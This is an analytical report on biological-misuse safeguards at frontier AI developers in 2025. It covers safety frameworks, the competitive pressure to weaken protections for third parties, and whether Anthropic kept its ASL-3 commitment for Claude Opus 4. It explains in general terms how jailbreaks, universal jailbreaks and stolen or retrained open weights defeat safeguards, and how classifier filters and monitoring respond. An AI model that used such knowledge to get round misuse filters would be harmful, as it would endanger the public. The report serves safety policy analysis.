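# Catastrophic-misuse safeguards at frontier AI developers during the competition of 2025

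## What had developers promised about dangerous biological capability by 2025?

Catastrophic-misuse safeguards are measures AI developers take to stop people from using their models to cause mass harm, above all with biological weapons. A developer may screen what users send and receive, guard the model's files against theft, or train the model to refuse dangerous requests. In September 2023 frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, began publishing policies that tied such measures to what their models could do. By the end of March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had each published one, though xAI's was a draft.

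At first the promises took little effort to keep, because no developer judged that its models had reached the level that required stronger biological protections. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that deep research, its tool for browsing the web and writing long reports, was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic switched on its stronger protections in May, and OpenAI followed in July. Both companies had to spend time and money on these protections while racing each other and their other rivals to release better models.

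### Why a helpful model can endanger strangers

Safeguards that stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen mostly protect people who are neither the developer nor its customers. A customer who gets bad tax advice from a chatbot can complain or go elsewhere, but a pathogen made with a model's help harms people who have never used the model and have no dealings with its developer. Customers may even find these safeguards a nuisance, as when a filter blocks a student's honest question about viruses.

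OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) treats quicker help for experts as only a "medium" risk, because experts already have the knowledge and have reputations to lose. It treats help for novices as more serious because extending the ability to anyone who has taken an introductory biology course adds a great many possible attackers, and biological and chemical weapons have lower material requirements than the alternatives. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) makes a similar argument and adds that there is no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace.

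The quantity at issue is uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task beyond what their other resources allow. A model that only repeats what people can already find in textbooks or through search engines provides no uplift. Researchers can measure uplift by giving some participants a model and a search engine, others only the search engine, and comparing their results. OpenAI outlined such a trial in its framework, with biology undergraduates and with scientists who have doctorates.

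How much uplift a model appears to give depends on the point of comparison. Anthropic chose the online resources of 2023, while Amazon's framework uses whatever research and tools are public at the time. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which most of the large developers belong, points out a problem with a moving baseline. As public resources improve, each new model can look like a small step beyond them while the absolute danger keeps growing. A fixed year avoids this problem but becomes outdated. The Forum also conceded that nobody had settled what "significant" uplift means, which leaves each company to decide for itself.

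Developers had tied their promises to a model's capability, so the promises apply once a model crosses the threshold, whatever else an attacker may lack. A fair objection to this approach is that a would-be attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials, which a model does not supply, so a model beyond the threshold does not make an attack likely. The Forum accepted that attackers need more than instructions, and concluded that crossing the threshold should mainly prompt further assessment or safeguards.

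An attacker can get access to a dangerous model by two routes. The first is the developer's own service, where the developer can train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious accounts, and add a classifier guard, a separate model that reads inputs and outputs and blocks a defined class of harmful content. Attackers try to get around these safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Most jailbreaks work only some of the time and on some questions. A universal jailbreak is a single prompting strategy that reliably defeats the safeguards across a whole domain. It is much more serious because making a weapon takes many steps, and an attacker would need help with many of them.

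The other route is through the model's weights, its trained parameters. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot screen requests with classifiers or close accounts, and can retrain it until it stops refusing. People can get a copy by stealing the weights, or by downloading them if the developer has published them, as with "open-weight" models. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that a system might be unable to pass its tests against misuse if the weights were public. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to address misuse before release, because they cannot recall the files afterward.

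Weight security is the protection of a model's weights against theft. The usual measure is a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. Level 2 should stop most professional but opportunistic attackers, level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and the top two levels are meant to stop the most capable state agencies.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which capabilities trigger which protections. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's framework, which took effect on 31 March 2025, is the most detailed of the early ones.

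Anthropic committed to full testing only when a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. That meant either a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines training computation with improvements in algorithms, or six months of accumulated gains from fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model. Staff would map how an attacker might use the model, then try hard to draw out the relevant skills. They would test versions without safety training, because refusals can hide a model's abilities, and would assume that a real attacker might have a jailbreak or a stolen copy of the model.

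Next, the company compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger protections. Anthropic chose to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was well short of it. Its first use of the stronger protections, for Claude Opus 4, was a precautionary activation, meaning that Anthropic applied them before anyone had established that the model had crossed the threshold.

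The threshold fixes the safeguards. For biological weapons Anthropic required AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which has one standard for each route to misuse:

- Under the deployment standard, attackers with realistic resources must be highly unlikely to extract dangerous help consistently. Anthropic must also find and repair jailbreaks quickly, and monitor the system once it is in use.
- Under the security standard, the weights must be well protected against criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees. Anthropic left out state programmes that target it specifically, along with roughly ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state. It expected to need 5 to 10% of its employees in security or related work.

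Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, would make the final decision to release a model after reading a report on the safeguards. They would then share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the board. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking answers in one domain. If it could not do that, it would withdraw the model or, where the weakness lay in security, delete the weights. If several interim measures were good enough, Anthropic would pick the one that changed least for customers. This is sensible, but it depends heavily on what counts as good enough, and the people who decide that also run the business.

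At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group would make recommendations, the company's leaders would decide, and the board could overrule them. OpenAI also promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations, at intervals chosen by the advisory group or the company's leaders. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions at any developer comes from the system card, the report that a developer publishes on a model's tests and safeguards.

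### The Seoul commitments and the five policies

Safety frameworks, at first the practice of two or three companies, became something like an industry standard in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025 (archive copy: AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

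Although strongly worded, the Seoul commitments were voluntary, and each company would set its own thresholds. Signatories could also change their approach as the science developed, so a company could rewrite its policy without breaking the commitments if it told the public and gave reasons.

The frameworks that followed have similar outlines. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of the frameworks as they stood in March 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, eleven had measures to secure model weights, and eight set conditions for halting a deployment. The table gives the biological part for the five developers that matter most here. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

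| Developer and policy | Biological threshold | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.1 | CBRN-3: the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and deploy CBRN weapons | ASL-3 protections for deployment and security; otherwise limits on release and further training |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* | High: the model enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or helps anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a CBRN threat | No deployment until mitigations bring the risk down to "medium"; tighter security against weight theft |
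| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 2.0 | CBRN uplift 1: the model significantly assists an actor with few resources, with a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties | Recommended security at about RAND level 2; deployment mitigations; conditions for halting |
| xAI, draft *Risk Management Framework* | Scores on public biology tests, with placeholder values | "Heightened safeguards" for requests with a foreseeable risk of mass violence; no conditions for halting |
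| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* | Threat scenarios, such as small groups of low or moderate skill consistently carrying out complex laboratory work | Access for a core research team only at high risk; an end to development at critical risk that Meta cannot mitigate |

All five developers worried about roughly the same kind of person, someone with modest training who intended harm, but their promises varied considerably more.

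OpenAI's rule barred deployment of any model whose risk after mitigation scored above medium. This outright bar makes the rule look like the strictest, but a model with High biological capability could still go on sale if OpenAI judged that its safeguards had brought the risk down to medium, and restricting the model to trusted users might be enough. OpenAI (2025) repeated the rule in a 7 February update for the Paris summit, so it was still in force then. Two months later the company replaced the framework with a new version.

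Anthropic and Google DeepMind worded their capability thresholds similarly, but their security commitments differed more than that wording suggests. Anthropic undertook to resist attackers close to those in RAND's level 3, including organised criminals and its own employees. For much the same capability, Google DeepMind recommended, rather than required, level 2. Even if both companies had kept their promises to the letter, a capable criminal gang would have found Google DeepMind's weights easier to steal than Anthropic's.

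Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. This is a higher bar than a significant increase in ability, since it would presumably exclude cases where an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Even at the critical risk level, Meta promised protection against theft only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". At the moderate level, security would depend on how Meta, a company known for publishing its models' weights, chose to release the model.

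xAI's draft is the hardest to hold anyone to. It named four biology tests and put an "X%" beside each, with an example figure in brackets. On the Virology Capabilities Test the example was 15%, against 22.1% for the average expert virologist. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, it was 65%, although GPT-4, a model of 2023, had already scored 82.2%. Read as a threshold of capability, 65% would have caught a model two years old. It makes better sense as a ceiling on what a model should answer with its safeguards running, and xAI did say that the tests could serve to measure both ability and resistance to misuse. A reader of the draft could not tell which number would bind the company, or to what. Of the five, xAI was also the only one for which METR found no conditions for halting either deployment or development, though it had signed the pledge at Seoul not to deploy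 a model whose risks it could not contain.

### The race, and how to judge the promises

The developers had to keep these promises under heavy competitive pressure. Release dates give a rough measure of it. Five companies released a new leading model within 47 days: xAI's Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on 27 February, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and Meta's Llama 4 on 5 April. Anthropic thought that a full round of testing and the decision on it should ideally take about a month, so a developer that paused to test carefully or finish a safeguard could expect a rival to release a new model before it was done. The dates do not establish whether any company gave way to this pressure.

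Comparing developers' conduct with their promises is difficult because the promises are often loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a December assessment of twelve frameworks, found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. It is therefore better to ask five narrower questions about each developer than to give a single verdict of "kept" or "broken", which would hide most of what matters.

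1. **Did the developer acknowledge the threshold in time?** Safeguards fall due only once a company accepts that its model has reached the threshold, or that it cannot rule this out. A developer that tests late, or publishes no finding, can avoid the obligation without ever breaking it.

2. **Were the protections in place at release?** For a model on the developer's own service, a filter that arrives a month after launch leaves a month of exposure. For open weights it arrives too late to matter.

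3. **Did the developer leave the standard unlowered?** Policies may properly change as evidence comes in. The suspicious case is a change that makes the test easier shortly before a model has to pass it, or a rival-adjustment clause, which lets a developer weaken its protections because of what competitors do.

4. **Did the protections cover every product that needed them?** The same model may reach users through a chat application, a programming interface and another company's cloud. An attacker needs only the least protected of these.

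5. **Did they work?** A classifier guard can be running on launch day and fall to a universal jailbreak within the week. Outside testers can look for such failures in a public service. Weight security is much harder to check, since a theft may go unnoticed and a company that does notice one has reasons to keep quiet.

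## Why would protections for third parties be expected to erode first?

Competition is expected to wear down third-party protections first because a company usually earns something back from protecting its customers, but much less from protecting strangers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied this familiar point about product safety to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019).

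### What companies earn from safety

According to Askell and colleagues, buyers, courts and regulators give companies financial reasons to make safe products. Buyers avoid products they know to be dangerous, or pay less for them. Courts can make a company compensate the people it harms, and regulators can fine it or impose stricter rules. Askell and colleagues thought these incentives were weaker for AI than for most products, because buyers cannot judge the safety of a large neural network for themselves and the developer may misjudge it too. An AI company that dislikes one country's rules can also generally move to another.

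Even where the incentives work, they protect customers better than outsiders. Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 over a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. Economists call harm to people who are not part of the sale a negative externality. Society gains when the company prevents this harm, but little of the gain reaches the company, so Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on prevention.

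They apply the same reasoning to misuse, using facial recognition as an example. A company might prefer to build a system that nobody could use to suppress political speech. But if the company faces no legal liability and no regulation requires this safeguard, it may cost more than it returns. Microsoft called for regulation of facial recognition for this reason.

Catastrophes widen the gap, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. For example, a company worth $200 billion could pay for at most a tenth of a $2 trillion disaster, even if a court found it wholly responsible. This is partly offset when a disaster, such as a pandemic, reaches much of the population. It would also hurt the company and its customers, so the company has some reason of its own to prevent it.

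A company with no competitors would face all of these incentives too, but competition adds time pressure. Suppose each company would rather come first than second, and second than third. Testing and safeguards use staff and time that could go into the product. If one company cuts them, its expected place improves and its rivals' places worsen, which gives the rivals a reason to cut as well. They may all end up in roughly the same positions as before, with riskier products.

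Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces already make these companies pay for much of the harm their failures cause. On this view, competition erodes protections against harms that companies do not have to pay for.

Two of their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, although companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and often do better. They also assume that companies care only about profit. The three authors did not believe this, since the people who run, fund and staff AI companies care what their products do.

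### Dafoe and the question of externalities

A race to the bottom may not require harm to outsiders. Dafoe (2020) argued in *AI Governance* that a high-stakes race makes every party more willing to cut corners on safety, and he extended the claim to any human value that gets in the way of competitive performance. He gave privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly as examples of values that economic competition may already have eroded.

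In an online discussion of the essay, a commenter objected that competition often improves safety, since parents pay extra for safe baby products and carmakers advertise their safety records. The commenter agreed that competition would probably make AI less safe, but attributed this to externalities, because an unsafe AI system risks harming people who have no part in the sale. If advanced AI threatened only its developers and their customers, the commenter wrote, AI safety would not be a big problem.

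Dafoe replied that he had meant the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, rather than the safety of a consumer choosing a product. Competition encourages safety when it helps a company win. He therefore suggested thinking of "safety" as the residual that companies neglect after doing everything that also improves performance.

He also defined competitive pressure as how much a company's chance of winning rises when it invests a little more in winning while its rivals' investment stays the same. In a lottery, extra effort changes nothing, so the pressure is zero. It is also close to zero for a company so far ahead or behind that extra effort makes little difference. It is greatest when companies are closely matched.

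Dafoe accepted that externalities can make such a race much worse, but held that one can happen without them. A person may rationally accept more danger to themselves to keep up in a fiercer contest. He compared this to an auction in which every bidder pays their bid, win or lose. Bidders spend heavily though most get nothing, and they spend more as the prize grows. Each contestant's effort also lowers everyone else's chances of winning, so together they put in too much effort.

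The history of seat belts complicates the commenter's argument. Another participant noted that carmakers took decades to make seat belts standard. The commenter replied that buyers had not wanted them, and cited an account in which only 2% of Ford buyers paid $27 for the option. Seat belts protect the customer, so a safeguard can protect customers and still earn the company almost nothing.

Dafoe's residual is therefore the better guide to which safeguards are at risk. Companies have the least reason to keep safeguards that do not help sell the product, whoever they protect. Nearly all third-party protections fall into this group, while customer protections do so only when customers do not notice them or do not care. The externality explains why third-party protections are, on average, more at risk than customer protections.

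The idea that third-party protections erode first is an inference from the arguments of Dafoe and of Askell and colleagues, who did not state it there. It combines their claim that competition makes every safeguard more expensive to keep with the further premise that only some safeguards bring in revenue to cover the expense.

### A rule for keeping or dropping a safeguard

A simple rule makes the inference exact. Suppose a company that cares only about profit is deciding whether to keep a safeguard for another year. Keeping it pays if

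**R + λB ≥ C + D**

where the letters have these meanings:

- **R** is what buyers pay for the safeguard, including sales the company would lose without it.
- **B** is the expected harm to outsiders that the safeguard prevents, which is the reduction in the chance of a disaster multiplied by the damage. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a disaster costing 1,000,000 by a tenth of a percentage point has a B of 1,000.
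- **λ** (lambda) is the share of that harm the company would bear itself, through lawsuits, fines, a damaged reputation or losses to its own business.
- **C** is the cost of running the safeguard, mainly staff and computing.
- **D** is the profit the company loses to rivals because the safeguard delays a release, slows the product down or blocks harmless questions and so drives customers away.

If the company's leaders also care about strangers for their own sake, their concern works like a higher λ.

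The numbers in the table are invented, in any unit of money. The first three rows use C = 20 and D = 30.

| Safeguard | R | B | λ | R + λB | C + D | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects users | 60 | 0 | n/a | 60 | 50 | Keep |
| Protects third parties | 0 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 50 | Drop |
| Protects third parties, greater liability | 0 | 1,000 | 6% | 60 | 50 | Keep |
| Protects third parties, lower cost | 0 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 15 | Keep |

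In the second row, the company saves 50 by dropping a safeguard that prevents 1,000 of harm. Society saves less than 50, because much of D is profit that moves to a rival. The company would keep the safeguard if it bore at least 5% of the harm. A regulator could therefore preserve the safeguard by raising λ, and an engineer could do so by making it cheaper or less annoying to customers.

Changing only D shows the effect of competition. With no rivals, D is zero and each safeguard costs 20. The company keeps both, though the third-party safeguard, at λ = 2%, only breaks even. Once D rises above zero, the company drops that safeguard, but it keeps the user protection until D passes 40. Protection for third parties therefore erodes first, as predicted.

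Different numbers could reverse that order. A third-party safeguard that costs 15 in all would outlast a user protection that costs 50 and earns only 40. Third-party protections should therefore be expected to erode first only among safeguards of similar cost. This condition matters a good deal for biological misuse, since a filter on a narrow set of topics may not affect most customers, while a broad one may turn away paying biologists.

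B also depends on what rivals offer. In the third row, the company bears 6% of the harm and keeps the safeguard. If a rival releases an equally capable model without protection, and attackers responsible for half of the expected harm could use that model instead, the first company's safeguard prevents only 500 of harm. λB then falls to 30 and the company drops the safeguard. It would do the same if slightly more than a sixth of the harm could shift to the rival's model. Developers that adopt rival-adjustment clauses write this reasoning into their policies.

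This reasoning has two weaknesses. B shrinks only if the rival's model gives attackers the same help, so a company with the most capable model cannot cite a weaker one to argue that B has shrunk. A court or the public may also blame the company whose model an attacker used, even if another model would have worked as well. In that case, the company's own exposure falls by less than B does.

### What recent formal models assume

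B falls to zero for a careful company in the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). Each player decides how tightly to restrain its technology. Looser restraint makes the technology stronger and the player more likely to win, but past some unknown level it causes a catastrophe that hurts every player equally. Only the least restrained player affects the risk, so a more careful player could loosen its restraint to match without adding danger, and would win more often. In equilibrium, where no player gains by changing course alone, all players are therefore equally lax, and the player who values winning most determines how lax they can be.

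In Polborn's example, the loss from a catastrophe is ten times the gain from winning. With two players, his formula gives a chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium of about 7% when a technical edge matters moderately for who wins, and about 42% when the parameter for that edge is ten times as large. With five players, the figures are about 4% and 32%. More rivals make the race safer in this model because a small edge is less likely to beat all of them.

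Polborn's model has no third parties, so the players bear all the harm from a catastrophe themselves. They can still race recklessly, which supports Dafoe's reply to the commenter.

A year later, Polborn and two colleagues reached a different result about the effect of the number of rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the arrival of AGI becomes more likely to end in catastrophe.

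When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. According to an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's three authors work, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so the firm may as well stay in and try to win.

These two models differ on whether five developers are more dangerous than two, so the number of competitors in 2025 is poor evidence of danger on its own. In the later model, if one firm credibly commits to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too. A published safety framework might serve as such a commitment, but a voluntary policy that the developer can rewrite is not very credible.

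*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) comes closest to the keep-or-drop rule because it separates the harm to society from the part of that harm the firm pays for. Its model has two periods and a technology that is either safe or unsafe. A firm can release the technology in the first period, or test it first and decide in the second. If the technology proves unsafe after release, the firm can withdraw it and prevent further harm. This assumption fits an AI model on the developer's own servers much better than one with open weights.

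For a single firm, they calculate what share of the harm it should pay for so that its interests match society's. That share depends on how much customers gain from a safe product. If customers gain as much as the firm earns, the firm should pay for half of the harm, so λ would be 50%, far above the 2% in the invented example. Paying for all of the harm would make the firm too cautious, because it receives only part of the benefit.

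With two firms, Choi and colleagues add an advantage for moving first: a firm that releases a safe product early keeps more than half of the market when a rival arrives later. Some invented numbers show how this can start a race:

1. A safe product earns 1 in each period, an unsafe one costs the firm 4.5, and the chance that it is unsafe is 20%. Releasing it at once has an expected first-period value of 0.8 − 0.9, a loss of 0.1.
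2. Suppose that testing would reveal the truth with certainty, that the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, and that profit in the second period counts as much as profit in the first. Together the firms do best if both wait and test.
3. If an early firm would keep 70% of the market, its expected gain from getting ahead is 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.5), or 0.16. This exceeds the loss of 0.1, so each firm releases early whatever the other does.
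4. If it would keep only 60%, the gain is 0.08. Both firms waiting is then an equilibrium, and so is both rushing. A firm rushes only because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by the fear of missing out.
5. At 55% the gain is 0.04, and both firms wait.

Competition can also make firms too slow to release. When the two products are likely to share the same flaws and testing reveals little, each firm may prefer to let the other release first and learn from what happens. Choi and colleagues, who built their model to study races, find this outcome at higher levels of risk than those that produce a race.

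Their remedy includes liability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of the AGI race, gives a reason to think liability could work even for disasters too large for any company to pay for. A developer that cannot tell how bad a failure would be must allow for the smaller failures it would have to pay for. Since small and extreme failures come from the same fault, guarding against the small ones also makes the extreme ones less likely. The argument concerns AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and it applies to biological misuse only where one safeguard stops both minor and catastrophic attacks.

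None of these models ranks safeguards by whom they protect. Polborn's model has a single level of restraint, Choi and colleagues' has a product that is either safe or unsafe, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' has a single division of resources between speed and safety. Given their assumptions, the models provide reasons to expect less safety under competition. The claim that third parties lose protection before customers do still depends on the rule.

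### What would count for and against the prediction

Developers do not publish their estimates of R, B, λ or D, so nobody can apply the rule directly to a real safeguard. The order and timing of their decisions are easier to observe, so outsiders can test the prediction by comparing two kinds of protection at the same company over the same months. A weakened biological safeguard would not be enough to confirm the prediction by itself, because a company in a hurry might be cutting all its safeguards.

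The prediction would gain support if a developer delayed a misuse filter, left a product uncovered or lowered a security standard while keeping or improving the protections its customers ask for, such as control over their own data. The support would be stronger if the lapses came close to rivals' releases and were more common at companies in a tight race than at companies far ahead or behind, as Dafoe's definition of pressure implies.

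Differences among the third-party protections would also help test the rule. Weight security keeps a dangerous model from attackers and a valuable product from competitors, so a company has a commercial reason to pay for some of it. A filter that blocks questions about viruses has no similar commercial benefit. If the rule is right, companies should weaken the filter sooner than the security, provided that the two cost about the same. They should also keep protections that the law requires, since the penalty for dropping them raises λ.

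Some observations would count against the prediction:

- A developer keeps an expensive third-party protection that no law requires and few customers want, while rivals sell similar models without one.
- Developers weaken customer protections just as early. Dafoe's broader claim, that competition erodes whatever does not help a company win, would then explain the record better.
- Developers relax safeguards for reasons unrelated to rivals, for instance because tests show that a filter mostly stops harmless questions.
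- One developer adopts a stronger safeguard and its competitors follow, as the commitment result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would suggest.

The first of these is the most important and the easiest to explain away. Someone who believes in the rule can always answer that the developer must have feared for its reputation, or expected regulation, and so had a higher λ than anyone thought. If λ can take whatever value fits the outcome, no outcome can contradict the rule. A fair test requires estimating λ from evidence independent of the decision, such as the laws in force, the company's exposure to lawsuits or what its staff said beforehand.

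The public record also favours the prediction for a reason unrelated to competition. Developers put their promises about biological misuse in versioned policies, so outsiders can compare versions and find weakened wording. They made fewer promises of that kind about the quality of customer support or the accuracy of answers, so outsiders have less earlier text to compare when those decline. A count of weakened promises would therefore include more protections for third parties than for customers, even if companies were neglecting both equally.

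## Did Anthropic keep its commitment when it released Claude Opus 4?

Anthropic kept its main commitment. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, with the ASL-3 protections that its policy required at the biological threshold. It applied them as a precaution because it could not show that the model was well short of that threshold.

Two related decisions are easier to criticise. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before Opus 4 had to meet it. It also relied on mixed evidence when it left Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model launched alongside Opus 4, under the older protections.

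### An early start

In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2, the baseline protections that all its models had carried until then. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company judged the model far enough below the threshold to do so. But the model had improved on some tests that stand in for the work of making a biological weapon, and Anthropic expected the model's successors to come close to the threshold or cross it soon.

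After that launch, Anthropic decided to put the stronger protections on its next top model even if tests had not yet shown a need for them. It wanted them ready in time and expected to need several rounds of repairs and improvements, which it preferred to begin early.

Starting early also made the promise cheaper to keep. A developer that waits for a conclusive test result before building a filter may have a finished model and no filter, and it then loses sales every week it spends building one. This loss is part of D in the keep-or-drop rule. Anthropic did much of the work before Opus 4 was ready, so finishing the safeguard would delay the release less.

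### What the tests of Opus 4 found

The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial described in the system card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic hired groups of eight to ten people through SepalAI and Mercor and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte staff then graded the plans against a rubric covering the main steps.

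The control group scored 25% on average, participants with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Dividing each model's score by the control group's gives an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the previous round of testing, had an uplift of 1.53 after Deloitte updated its rubric.

Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 acceptable and one of 5 or more a significant added risk. Opus 4's result was in the acceptable range, and a company looking for a reason to skip the protections could have cited it. Anthropic decided that the result was too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

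The size of the groups justified this caution. Anthropic gave a margin of ±13 percentage points for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. Within those margins, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 (50% against 38%) or as high as 6.3 (76% against 12%).

No model could have reached the upper threshold of five times the control score. The control score was 25%, so even a perfect plan would score only four times as high. Anthropic offered an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means the difference between the two scores, a perfect plan would miss that threshold as well, at 0.75. By these numbers, the trial could raise concern about a model but could hardly confirm it.

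The other tests were also inconclusive. In the virology tasks, an AI agent had to complete a long process that included designing laboratory protocols, and Anthropic counted the best of several attempts.

| Test | Levels Anthropic set | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.8 or less acceptable; 5 or more a significant added risk | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules the threshold out; above 0.80 rules it in | 0.55 | 0.83 |
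| Virology task 2 | Same | 0.635 | 0.720 |
| Questions on biological weapons answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4 passed the upper threshold on one virology task, but it did slightly worse on the weapons questions than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them. Anthropic put little weight on the weapons questions because the human marking was unreliable. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 posed substantially more risk in some parts of the process but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some of Anthropic's outside testers reported that Opus 4 behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried.

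All these tests measure knowledge and planning, and none involved a novice working in a laboratory. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how uplift in a written exercise translates into the real world. Still, it had gone further than its rivals. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven developers in July of that year, listed a trial with human participants only for Anthropic. OpenAI, one of the other six, had outlined such a trial in its own framework in 2023.

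To release Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic also had to establish that the model did not need ASL-4, the next level up. A model needs ASL-4 if it could substantially help a state weapons programme that has moderate resources and its own experts. A specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days with versions of Opus 4 that would not refuse requests, and found them about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at helping experts design new weapons. Opus 4 also scored clearly below the level of concern on four of six computational biology tasks. Anthropic concluded that the model was still far from the ASL-4 threshold.

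### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at the lower level

Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 was only a modest improvement on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was clearly behind Opus 4. The uplift trial supports this, as does Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 did not help enough to increase harm.

However, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed Sonnet 4 to stay at ASL-2 only if Anthropic showed that it was sufficiently far below the threshold, so ranking the two models was not enough. Sonnet 4 scored above 0.50 on both virology tasks, which put it in the middle range where Anthropic's own rules called for further evaluation. Anthropic said that Sonnet 4 remained below the upper line, but this test can clear a model only if it scores below the lower line. Participants in the uplift trial had also used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic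 planned more tests and did not expect them to change its decision.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical review from AI Lab Watch, a project that grades developers on safety, went further. It argued that Anthropic had not shown that Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous capabilities, and made the same criticism of Google DeepMind over Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI over o3-pro. The review seems right that this had not been proved, but it does not follow that Sonnet 4 was dangerous, since the trial and the specialists both placed it near an older model that Anthropic had already cleared. Anthropic acknowledged the threshold in good time for Opus 4, but for Sonnet 4 it relied on its own judgement where the policy asked for a demonstration.

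### The filters and what stood behind them

The main protection on Opus 4 was a set of filters that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. To build them, staff write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not help with. A language model then generates many example questions and answers of each kind, and Anthropic trains smaller models to tell them apart. One classifier checks what the user sends, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway through.

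Real-time filters have to be fast and cheap, so Anthropic added slower measures behind them:

- **Offline monitoring.** More powerful classifiers search past conversations for signs that someone got through. They cannot stop an answer, but they can reveal a jailbreak in use.
- **A bug bounty.** Anthropic pays between $1,500 and $26,000 to people who report a universal jailbreak. It also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for them.
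- **Rapid response.** When someone finds a jailbreak, a language model writes many variations on it, and Anthropic retrains the classifier on these. In a test on about 16,000 earlier prompts, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Training takes under an hour, though putting the new classifier into service can take days.
- **Exemptions.** Organisations with a legitimate need, such as some biology laboratories, can have certain filters lifted after Anthropic has vetted them. Their use remains under monitoring.

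All of this was in place on the day of release, so Anthropic met its commitment on timing. It is harder to say whether the safeguards met the policy's standard, because the policy required them to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse but set no numerical threshold for robustness. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interpreted the standard to mean that the company had to identify the most likely routes to a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. Anthropic conceded that stricter readings were possible, including one that also required protection against unlikely routes, but rejected them as disproportionate.

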